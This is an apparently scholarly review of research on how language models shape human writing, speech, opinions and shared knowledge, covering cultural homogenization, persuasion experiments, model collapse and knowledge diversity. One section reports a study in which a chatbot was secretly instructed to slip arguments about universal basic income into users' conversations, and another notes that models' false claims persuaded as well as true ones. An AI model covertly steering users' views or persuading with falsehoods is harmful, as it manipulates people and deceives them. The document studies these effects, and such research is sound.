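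Training a model on more text about a cultural group would help when a prompt shows that the user belongs to that group. It would also fill gaps in the model's knowledge, such as the names of dishes in Malayalam. Better post-training data would matter more for the model's default answers, which it gives when a prompt doesn't indicate the user's group, and developers would need far less of this data than of web text.

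The content of local-language text also matters. Hindi pages translated from American websites would teach a model Hindi but little about India. For some languages, collecting all available text would also bring in a lot of official writing. State-controlled outlets, which in this classification include the American broadcaster Radio Free Asia, supply about a tenth of all Uyghur web text. A developer who wants a model to learn how Uyghurs themselves describe their lives would have to look beyond the web, to sources such as books and recorded interviews.

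## Whether using a model changes what people write, say and believe

A daughter can read out a eulogy that a model drafted without changing her own idea of a good father. Readers of an experiment on users therefore need to know whether the researchers measured the text people produced, the opinions they expressed with the model's help, or what they still said or believed after they stopped using it.

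### Essays written with suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States to write four short texts in English. Three were about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o. When these writers paused, up to ten suggested words appeared in grey, and they could press tab to accept them or keep typing.

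The first food GPT-4o suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. It switched to Indian suggestions once a writer typed something Indian. On average, its suggestions made up 53 percent of the text in Indian writers' essays and 42 percent in American writers' essays.

The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A simple program that guessed the writer's country was right for 90.6 percent of texts written without suggestions and 83.5 percent of texts written with them. For the emails, which gave writers little reason to mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. That is only slightly better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right for 55 percent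 of the emails written with suggestions.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the direction of the change by comparing texts written with the model's suggestions to texts written without them by people from the other country. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. This is weak evidence of a shift towards American style. Indians accepted more of the suggestions, so part of the difference may be due to their essays containing more model text. The statistical tests also treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

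Some changes concerned content. An Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with her family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, also mentioned lamps, along with fireworks, but ended with family gatherings, joyous celebrations and a time of happiness and warmth, which would suit almost any holiday. Indian public figures appeared in 13 of 24 essays written without suggestions and 16 of 36 written with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

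The study measured only text that people wrote while suggestions were on the screen. It didn't have them write again without suggestions, so it can't show whether the Indian participants' own style had changed.

### Essays that change their argument

A model can also affect which side an essay takes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this effect, in which 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked, and the other 45 wrote without a model. About half of the 55 had the model write a large part of their essay. The rest used it for facts or advice, or barely used it.

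The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users of the model than among people who wrote without one. Heavy users' essays contained about half as many pronouns, because they relied less on personal experience. These users rated their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone. Participants who used the model only for facts or advice wrote essays much like those of the control group.

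The trial randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write. Suppose 20 of 50 people are undecided about money and happiness, and 15 of them hand the essay to a model, along with 10 of the other 30. Then 60 percent of heavy users are undecided, compared with 40 percent of the group. Heavy users' essays would be neutral more often even if the model expressed each person's view perfectly. Comparing all 55 people who could use the model with all 45 who could not would avoid this problem. The trial measured opinions expressed with the model's help, so a neutral essay doesn't show that its author had become neutral.

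Abdulhai and colleagues also examined editing, using 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before chatbots were widely used. The students had revised their drafts after comments from an expert, and the researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, kept that conclusion but reversed the reason for it, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

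A student who read that sentence might well have rejected it. No author saw or approved these edits, so the test shows which edits models propose but not whether people would accept them.

Professionals do sometimes submit such text. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Each paper had one review that detection software classified as written by a person and one that it classified as written by a model. The reviews classified as model-written gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the others. The difference is 0.3 points, although the paper's abstract reports a full point. The model-written reviews also focused less on whether a paper was clear and more on whether others could reproduce its results. Differences between papers can't explain this, because each pair of reviews dealt with the same paper, but differences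 between reviewers might. Reviewers who let a model write their reviews may already have been less interested in clarity.

### Traces of a first language

Researchers who write in English often leave traces of their first language, such as how often they use "the" or how they build long sentences. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, tested whether these traces are disappearing. They trained two language models to guess, from a paper's title and abstract, which of eight groups its authors belonged to: speakers of American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. They then ran the models on 1,200 computational linguistics abstracts, 400 from each of three periods.

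The better of the two was right for 72.8 percent of abstracts published up to 2015, 65.0 percent of those from 2016 to 2022, and 63.3 percent of those from 2023 to 2025. Guessing at random would give 12.5 percent. The first fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second could be. Much of the change came before ChatGPT, when translation programs based on neural networks were becoming widely available. But with 400 abstracts in each period, the data are also compatible with a second fall of about eight percentage points, so they don't rule out an effect from language models.

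The results varied widely by language. The program recognized 72 percent of the Japanese abstracts from the first period, 42 percent from the second and 30 percent from the third. The figures for Chinese were 92, 88 and 86 percent. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers may use Chinese models, which might standardize English differently, but they have no data on which tools the researchers used. They also inferred each author's language from the author's name and institution, so some labels will be wrong.

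They also had models rewrite all the abstracts, with instructions ranging from light proofreading to fully improving the style. After GPT-4o rewrote the pre-2016 abstracts, the program's accuracy fell from 73 to 48 percent, and the share of British abstracts it recognized fell from 56 to 11 percent. It labelled about twice as many abstracts American as before, but the number it labelled Korean also rose by about 80 percent, which a drift towards American English alone would not explain.

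Utami and Sasano warn that the rewriting test gives an upper bound on the effect of current practice, because not all authors use models and those who do may ask for help with only a sentence or two. Like the experiment with Indian and American writers, the study measured text, not changes in the writers themselves, so a Japanese researcher whose abstract reads like an American's may still write her emails as she always has.

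### Words people say without a model

Spontaneous speech is better evidence than writing that people have taken up a model's language, because speakers can't paste it in. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for words typical of ChatGPT in 824,634 podcast episodes, screened to exclude scripted ones. They identified these words by having GPT models edit human texts and counting which words became more common. "Delve" was at or near the top of the list, along with "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous".

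A word can become more popular for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, so the researchers estimated how often people would have said each word if ChatGPT had not been released. They did this with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose use had risen and fallen in the same way before the release in November 2022. If the control predicts that 100 episodes in a month will contain "delve" and 144 do, the estimated effect is a 44 percent increase. That was the estimate for science and technology podcasts between 13 and 18 months after the release. In a sample covering all subjects, it was only 9 percent.

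By the end of the study, "delve" had fallen to 15 percent below the control in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below it in the general sample. The decline began around the time OpenAI released GPT-4o to free users and more people came to know the word as a sign of machine-written text. Speakers may have been hearing it less, or avoiding it so as not to sound like a chatbot. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their controls. Of the 36 words most typical of the models, 28 became more common after the release, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

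The podcasts can't show whether a particular speaker got a word from a chatbot, from an article written with one, or from a colleague. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 496 people identified pictures from a chatbot's descriptions. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent of the time.

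This is direct evidence that people keep using a model's words for at least a few minutes after the conversation ends. People also pick up words from one another, so it doesn't show that models are special. Someone who says "mug" instead of "cup" still has the same concept of what she is drinking from. In Liapis and Panagopoulos's terms, the experiment demonstrates uptake, and the podcasts suggest that some words persist, but neither shows that people draw different distinctions than before.

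### Opinions after the model has gone

The first evidence that writing with a model can shift people's opinions came from models much weaker than today's. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the writers' answers to a survey they took straight afterwards. The study did not establish whether the change in views lasted.

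*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) followed people for longer on a similar subject, but in conversation rather than shared writing. In a pilot study, the researchers encouraged participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. They had instructed the chatbot to argue to one group that social media is good for mental health, and to give a second group both sides. In a survey taken while these instructions were in force, the first group's views were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than the second group's. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from chance.

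The effect on one belief faded more slowly. For eight weeks, people who had talked to the one-sided chatbot remained less likely, by about 0.1 standard deviations, to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. They may have remembered something about the evidence after their general attitude had returned to its earlier level. However, the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, and the belief was one of several items they tested.

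Leading models now persuade better than most people who persuade for a living, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or a model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, a model raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

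The models' advantage came largely from providing more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. A model limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones.

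Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants to rate the same positions again five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 did so, most of them after ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

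### Covert argument over eight weeks

Participants in these persuasion experiments discussed a subject the researchers had chosen, but in ordinary chatbot use the subject would have to come up first. For their main experiment, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service and had 3,160 registered American voters use it for tasks such as planning trips and looking things up. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 1,422 of them to a version with secret instructions to add a sentence or two about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation touched on jobs, money or a related topic. This version argued against the policy with supporters and for it with opponents. The other participants used an ordinary version for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

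Eight weeks of covert argument shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. When the researchers treated one of the questions as a vote for or against a payment of $1,500 a month, the effect was 1 percentage point for covert argument and 21 points for the open conversation. The 1-point estimate is very uncertain (range −1.6 to 3.7) and compatible with no effect. The comparison in standard deviations uses more of the data and suggests that open persuasion was about ten times as strong.

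The covert chatbot seldom got its chance. It raised the subject in about 3.4 percent of conversations, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject. But rarity explains only part of the gap. Being assigned to the covert version raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If those who never heard it did not change their minds, the average effect on those who did was

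0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the effect of open persuasion. The remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words on the policy per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot persuaded openly. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to argue heard more arguments, but they were no more persuaded.

Timing also favoured the open conversation. The researchers measured its effect within minutes, while the final survey of the covert version came after weeks of use, and many users had last heard an argument days or weeks earlier. Among covert users who had given the chatbot an opening to argue in the previous 24 hours, the effect was 0.10, although these people were not a random group. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small, so the open conversation's effect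 was measured only just after it ended. If that effect faded as quickly as the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the gap between the two versions would be much narrower some months later.

Even with this restrained approach, users of the covert version were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. The result fits the argument that audiences select from what they hear, but in this case people knew they held the opinion and the chatbot was arguing against it.

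### Why a cultural default is different

A company that secretly instructs its chatbot to favour a policy wants users to adopt that position, but a model can favour one culture's customs without anyone intending it. When GPT-4o suggested Christmas to Indian writers, it offered a likely continuation, with no argument for preferring Christmas to Diwali. The writers could accept the suggestion without considering which festival was better.

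Defaults could be much weaker than persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people changed their views more when they heard more checkable claims, and suggesting a festival makes no such claim. The covert remarks about basic income had little effect even though they contained arguments.

There are also reasons to expect a cultural default to have a larger effect. It can influence any request that doesn't specify a culture, such as one for an email, a bedtime story or advice about a quarrel with a sister, whereas the covert chatbot could bring up basic income only when the conversation turned to jobs and money. Users are also less likely to be on their guard against a default than against repeated remarks about basic income, and, like the daughter with her eulogy, they may present the model's wording as their own. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people who wrote with a one-sided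 assistant later reported views closer to its side, though that assistant was also built to take a position.

The direction of the influence also differs. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against each user's view, so it pushed supporters of basic income one way and opponents the other. If it had moved equal numbers of both by the same amount, average support would not have changed. A default pulls everyone towards the same point, so even a small effect could add up across a country.

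None of these experiments tested whether using a model causes a lasting change in people's cultural values, such as how much respect they think children owe their parents. Agarwal and colleagues argue that what people write can change what they think, so constant Western suggestions might alter how people see their own culture. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but their results concern essays. The studies that followed people for weeks or months asked about policies and social media, and opinions on these topics may change more easily than values people learned as children.

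Agarwal and colleagues gave their participants a short values questionnaire after the writing tasks. They used it to check that the Indians and Americans in their sample held different values, and found differences on eight of ten. Because suggestions were assigned at random, one could also compare the values of Indians who wrote with and without them. But with 36 people in one group and 24 in the other, this comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. A few minutes of suggested phrases are very unlikely to have that much effect.

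A proper test would need to be far larger and longer. Researchers could give some people in Ghana a model with its usual defaults and others a model adjusted to local values. After a year they would withdraw the models, wait some months, and then ask both groups about family, religion and authority. A third group without any model would show whether values were changing anyway. If the true effect were as small as the one Velez and colleagues found, a simple comparison would need about 13,600 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Velez and colleagues needed fewer because they had asked participants about basic income several times before the experiment, which let them account for existing differences between participants.

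## Whether individual changes add up to a change in shared language and knowledge

People who never use a chatbot still read text that models have written. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24 percent of the pages in Common Crawl in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

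### How much text models write or edit

Detectors of machine-written text make mistakes in both directions, so counting the pages they flag is not enough. Suppose a detector catches 70 percent of the pages that contain model text and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. If it flags 25 percent of all pages, the true share is

(0.25 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) ≈ 0.31

Visokay and colleagues applied this correction with different error rates for different kinds of page. They estimated the false-alarm rates from pages that Common Crawl collected before 2022, when hardly any web text came from models. The correction is weakest outside English. Their detector caught only 36 percent of the model-written test passages in other languages, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages for which they had no test passages.

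Model text is unevenly spread. It appeared on 32.8 percent of English-only pages but 17.0 percent of pages with no English, and on 29.5 percent of .com pages but 5.8 percent of .gov pages. It was also more common on sites that few important sites link to (27.5 percent) than on the most central ones (11.6 percent). The less-linked sites, which include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor, probably get fewer readers per page than Wikimedia or the *Financial Times*, so model text likely makes up less than a quarter of what people read online.

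Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found clear signs of AI authorship on only 10 percent of English pages in July 2026. They used the same detector but reported the share of pages it flagged, without the correction above. Missed pages explain little of the gap. The detector flagged about 1 percent of their pages from before ChatGPT, and with that false-alarm rate instead of 5 percent, the correction would raise their estimate only to about 13 percent. A difference in how strictly the two studies flagged pages probably explains more, since the detector flagged 4.5 percent of early English-only pages in the other study. A lightly edited page may therefore count in one estimate but not in the other.

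The share is higher among new pages. In a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though Pew notes that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues estimated in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026) that models had written or helped write 35 percent of newly published websites by mid-2025.

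Institutions also use models, and an institution's wording can become a standard for others. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that up to 24 percent of the text in corporate press releases and about 14 percent in United Nations press releases came from models by September 2024. Growth had slowed by then, but this may be because newer models had become harder to detect. In Japan, *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) classified 19.2 percent of 12,101 research project abstracts from the 2026 fiscal year as AI-generated.

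The highest figures come from biomedical research. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, counted 379 words that models favour. One of them, "these", appeared in 50 percent of abstracts in December 2025, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33 percent. Even if every abstract that a model had touched contained the word, the share of such abstracts would have to be at least

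(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25

Holzwarth and colleagues analyzed many words together and estimated that language models were used in 68 percent of abstracts and 89 percent of full papers. The estimate for full papers includes those in which a model edited only one part.

Holzwarth and colleagues also found that vocabulary had converged. Before 2023, papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers used the marker words much less often than papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025, the two groups used them almost equally often. Published language became less varied across a whole profession, and this change probably helped many authors get past a language barrier. Like Utami and Sasano's results, this finding is about published text, not how the authors write on their own.

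Dolezal and colleagues found that a rise in model-written text on the web was associated with less varied meaning and a more positive tone. They found no significant fall in factual accuracy or stylistic variety. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, they tested six common fears about the web on 33 monthly samples and found support only for the narrower meaning and the more positive tone. The narrower range of meaning could reflect a change in who publishes. If models make it cheap to set up marketing sites, new websites will resemble one another more even if nobody's ideas have changed.

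### Writers and models that adapt to each other

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked out mathematically how such convergence could develop over time. Their model describes a writer's style by how often she uses each of several linguistic features. Suppose the choice is between "kindly" and "please" in written requests, and let *p* be the share of a writer's requests that use "kindly". She has a preferred rate *r*, and the language model uses the word at rate *q*. In each round she moves part of the way towards a mixture of the two:

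new *p* = (1 − α) *p* + α [(1 − λ) *r* + λ*q*]

Here α is the speed at which she adapts, and λ is her conformity, the weight she gives to the language model's usage over her own preference. If the developer keeps training the language model on what people write, its usage changes as well:

new *q* = β*q* + (1 − β) × (weighted average of everyone's new *p*)

β is how much of its old usage the language model retains. The weights depend on how much each group contributes to the new training text, which may differ from its share of the population.

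Suppose one group of writers prefers "kindly" in 20 percent of requests and supplies 90 percent of the text, while another prefers it in 80 percent and supplies 10 percent. Everyone has a conformity of 0.5, α is 0.2, and β is 0.5. The language model starts at 0.2. In the first round, the larger group stays at 0.2. The smaller group's target is 0.5, halfway between 0.8 and 0.2, and the group moves a fifth of the way there, to 0.74. The weighted average is now 0.254, and the language model moves halfway to it, from 0.2 to 0.227.

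The process eventually stops at a shared norm of

*q* = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

The larger group ends at 0.23, halfway between 0.2 and 0.26, and the smaller group ends at 0.53, halfway between 0.8 and 0.26. The smaller group moves by 0.27 and the larger one by 0.03, although their members were equally willing to conform. α and β affect how quickly the groups reach these final values, but not the values themselves.

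The groups would converge just as much if the language model were never retrained on people's writing. If it stayed at 0.2, the larger group would remain at 0.2 and the smaller would settle at 0.5, again leaving a gap of 0.3. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that when everyone has the same conformity, retraining changes the norm people move towards but not the distances between them. In this example, retraining even helps the smaller group a little, because the norm partly reflects its usage.

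Personalization can preserve more variety. Each writer then has her own version of the language model, and a number ρ sets how much its updates depend on her writing rather than everyone's. If ρ is two thirds, the smaller group's version settles at 0.53 instead of 0.26 and shifts its users much less from their preferred rate.

| Language model | Larger group | Smaller group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
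| None | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Shared and updated | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Personalized, ρ = 2/3 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

If ρ were 1, both groups would end at the rates they preferred. This requires the chatbot's usage to follow the user's, so remembering only her name and job would not be enough.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that preferences stay fixed. A writer in the smaller group always feels some pull back towards 0.8, however long she uses the language model. But her children might learn what sounds right from text in which "kindly" appears 53 percent of the time. If that became their preferred rate, the gap would shrink again in their generation. Liapis and Panagopoulos's recursive semantic normalization allows for such a shift in standards, but this model does not. The model also leaves out the influence of teachers, colleagues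 and films, and it describes only style, not beliefs. Thejaswi and colleagues ran it only on simulated writers, and nobody has yet measured λ for real ones.

### Conforming more than is good for everyone

Thejaswi and colleagues then let writers choose their own conformity, with a language model that stays fixed. Each writer gains from being close to its norm, because editors and readers find standard prose clear. Call the strength of this reward *b*. She also bears a cost, of strength *c*, for departing from her own style, and gets a benefit, of strength θ, from differing from other writers. If these numbers are the same for everyone and *b* is more than twice θ, each writer does best for herself with a conformity of

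λ = (*b* − θ) / (*b* − θ + *c*)

while the group as a whole would do best with

λ = (*b* − 2θ) / (*b* − 2θ + *c*)

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and θ = 1, writers choose 2/3 when 1/2 would be better for them all. This happens because a writer who moves towards the norm also makes everyone else less distinctive, and she has no reason to consider their loss. Even a writer who refuses to conform becomes less distinctive, because the styles around her grow more alike and she has less to contrast with.

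The result depends on θ. If nobody cares about being distinctive, people conform exactly as much as they should, and the loss of variety is useful standardization. The proof also assumes that each writer departs from the norm in her own direction, and it counts only writers' payoffs. Readers may benefit when everybody uses the same terms in a safety manual. A writer who conforms would then be ignoring a benefit to others too, which could cancel or reverse the effect. People may therefore conform too much in eulogies but not in safety manuals.

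### When models learn from models

This convergence takes place among people and could happen even if developers never retrained a model. Model collapse is a different problem, in which models get worse because developers train them on text from earlier models. It can happen whether or not anyone reads that text.

Rare words and facts are the most likely to be lost. Suppose a word occurs in one sentence in 100, and the next model learns only from 100 sentences written by the current one. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens, the new model cannot learn the word, and neither can any later model trained only on its output. With 10,000 sentences, this word would almost certainly appear, but a word that occurs in one sentence in 10,000 would still have about a 37 percent chance of being missed.

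Developers can avoid collapse by keeping human text in the training data. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, note that on the real web, model text accumulates alongside human text rather than replacing it. Sampling less predictable answers also helps, because rare forms are then more likely to enter the next round of training data.

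Hodel and West tested a third remedy, using several different models. They divided the same Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, then retrained each group ten times on its pooled output. After every round they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text. The single model did best at first, since it had the most text to learn from, but it soon got worse. Over all ten rounds the group of four did best on average. The number of models mattered more than replacing a tenth of the output with original text or varying the sampling. The models were at most about a thousandth the size of leading ones, and they differed only in which random share of English Wikipedia they had learned from. The experiment shows that different models can correct one another's errors, but it doesn't test whether they would preserve different cultures.

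Preventing model collapse would not stop people from adapting to models. If the smaller group already writes "kindly" in only 53 percent of requests, a developer who trains only on human text will still find the word in 53 percent of that group's requests.

### Machine-written articles in small languages

Human-written text is hardest to obtain for small languages, where Wikipedia may supply much of what is online. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all the articles on Greenlandic Wikipedia, many of them with machine translation. Kenneth Wehr, the volunteer who managed the site, deleted most of the articles and later asked for it to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed.

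Developers train translation programs on Wikipedia articles. If the articles contain invented words or broken grammar, the next program learns these mistakes, and the next well-meaning outsider who uses it adds them to more articles. In a language with few articles, one person can have a large effect. If speakers have written 1,000 pages and an outsider adds 4,000, the outsider has supplied 80 percent of the pages. In Thejaswi and colleagues' terms, most of the weight in the updates would belong to somebody outside the community. The same 4,000 pages would make very little difference in English, which has millions of articles.

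Greenlanders still learn their language from their families, so the case doesn't show that anybody in Greenland speaks differently. The damage first affects learners, translation and the written record that later models will use. Such damage is also hard to measure in other languages. Visokay and colleagues' figure of 17.0 percent for non-English pages pools all languages, so some could have almost no model text while models have written most of what is online in others.

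### Text that passes through models repeatedly

One model may draft a company's press release, another may summarize it for a news site, and a chatbot may then summarize the news story for a reader. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied how such chains change a text. They gave a model a human-written text, passed the output to a fresh copy of the same model, and repeated this 50 times. They used 20 starting texts, six models from 2023 and 2024, and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

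At every step they measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was. Then they fitted a straight line that predicted each final score from the initial one:

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

If *s* is close to 1 and *I* is close to 0, the chains end close to where they start. If *s* is close to 0, they end in nearly the same place wherever they start, and the researchers call that place an attractor. Suppose *I* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2 for positivity, on a scale from −1 to 1. A text that starts at −1 ends at 0.2, and one that starts at 1 ends at 0.6. A text that starts at 0.5 stays there, so 0.5 is the attractor.

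Perez and colleagues found that texts passed repeatedly through models often differed significantly from the output of a single pass, so testing single answers can miss the drift. Attraction was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the instructions left the model more freedom. A model asked to rephrase a press release should therefore change it less than one asked to write a new article inspired by it. No people took part in these chains. An editor could stop the drift by comparing each version with the original, or speed it up by favoring the smoother version.

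### The range of knowledge people meet

Some fear a "knowledge collapse", in which people rely on an ever narrower set of ideas because they get their information through language models. In *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (October 2026), Cawley reported on a study that warned of this, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025). The study's results are less bleak than Cawley's headline.

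Wright and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, with 200 differently worded prompts for each. Software split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. For each topic the researchers then calculated the Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to count species:

D = e^(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of claims with meaning i. A model that makes ten different claims equally often scores 10. If one claim makes up 91 percent of its output and nine others 1 percent each, it scores only about 1.6, although it still makes all ten.

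In three of the four families of models, all except Qwen, newer versions generally made more varied claims than older ones. The most varied model, GPT-5, scored 2,621 on average, while up to 40 web pages per topic from a Google search scored 3,110, or 18.7 percent more. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reversed the comparison and reported that GPT-5 gave at least 18.7 percent less varied information than search, but on these averages the shortfall is about 16 percent.

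The comparison is between everything a model produces from 200 prompts and everything on dozens of web pages. Few people read 40 pages about the Falklands War, and someone who opens only the top result might learn less than from one chatbot answer. The gap matters more for a population, because a million chatbot users may bring many of the same facts to a conversation, while people who each open a few different pages bring different ones.

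Models made more varied claims when they could draw on web pages, and larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Web pages increased variety more for American topics than for many others, perhaps because Wright and colleagues searched from the United States. They also compared the claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The models reflected the English articles significantly more for five of eight countries, and the local ones more for none. The researchers asked their questions in English, so the result describes what an English-speaking reader would learn about these countries.

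Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that newer, leading models still often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few familiar ones. Hodel and West cite research that found broadly similar output both within one model and across different models. If so, switching to another company's chatbot would bring little variety. If two engineers who predict a flood consult different models and both get 6 metres, they share an error just as they would with one model. Likewise, if several companies' models use "kindly" in the same way, they would influence writers as a single shared model would.

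### Whether people stop adding to public knowledge

In 2026, Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar proposed a model of another route to knowledge collapse, which *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) assesses. When a programmer gets help on Stack Overflow, a public website for programming questions, the answer also helps everyone who later has the same problem. If a chatbot answers her privately, she gets the same help but nobody else benefits. If enough people stop making the effort that produces shared knowledge, the stock of it shrinks, and in the model a more accurate AI can eventually leave everyone worse off.

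Some evidence supports the first step. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* reports that public sharing on Stack Overflow fell by 25 percent. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites an estimate that Google's AI-written summaries reduced daily traffic to affected Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent. Fewer visits may mean that fewer people notice and correct errors.

The later steps are more doubtful. The result depends on how much AI help reduces people's effort, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that AI cannot produce general knowledge. That is already false in mathematics, where AI has proved new theorems, but it is more plausible for knowledge that only people can supply, such as why a village holds a ceremony. *When Search Eats the Web* mentions a model with the opposite result, in which AI takes over the easy tasks and training on people's contributions raises the overall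 quality.

### Telling the effect of models from ordinary change

Languages changed before chatbots existed, and Utami and Sasano found that traces of writers' first languages were already fading from research abstracts before 2023. Researchers who count words therefore need a baseline estimate of what would have happened without models, as Liapis and Panagopoulos ask. Holzwarth and colleagues made their estimate by extending the 2018–2022 trend, but they warn that this method becomes less reliable every year. People may copy the style of models when they write alone, or avoid words that would make them sound like a chatbot.

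The same word count can come from more direct use of models or from a lasting change in people's habits. For example, if 33 percent of unaided abstracts contain "these", then at least 25 percent of all abstracts were written with a model's help. If people had picked up the word from their reading and 38 percent of unaided abstracts now contained it, that minimum would fall to 19 percent. Detectors can't separate these causes either, because somebody who has absorbed a model's style may write text that looks machine-made.

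Comparing groups would help separate the effect of models from other causes. Suppose a phrase rises from 10 to 25 percent of texts in professions where most people use models, and from 10 to 14 percent in similar professions where employers forbid them. If the phrase would otherwise have spread equally in both, models account for 11 points of the 15-point rise. This estimate is probably too low, since people forbidden to use models still read text by people who use them. Researchers could test the assumption of equal spread by checking whether the two groups' language changed at similar rates before late 2022.

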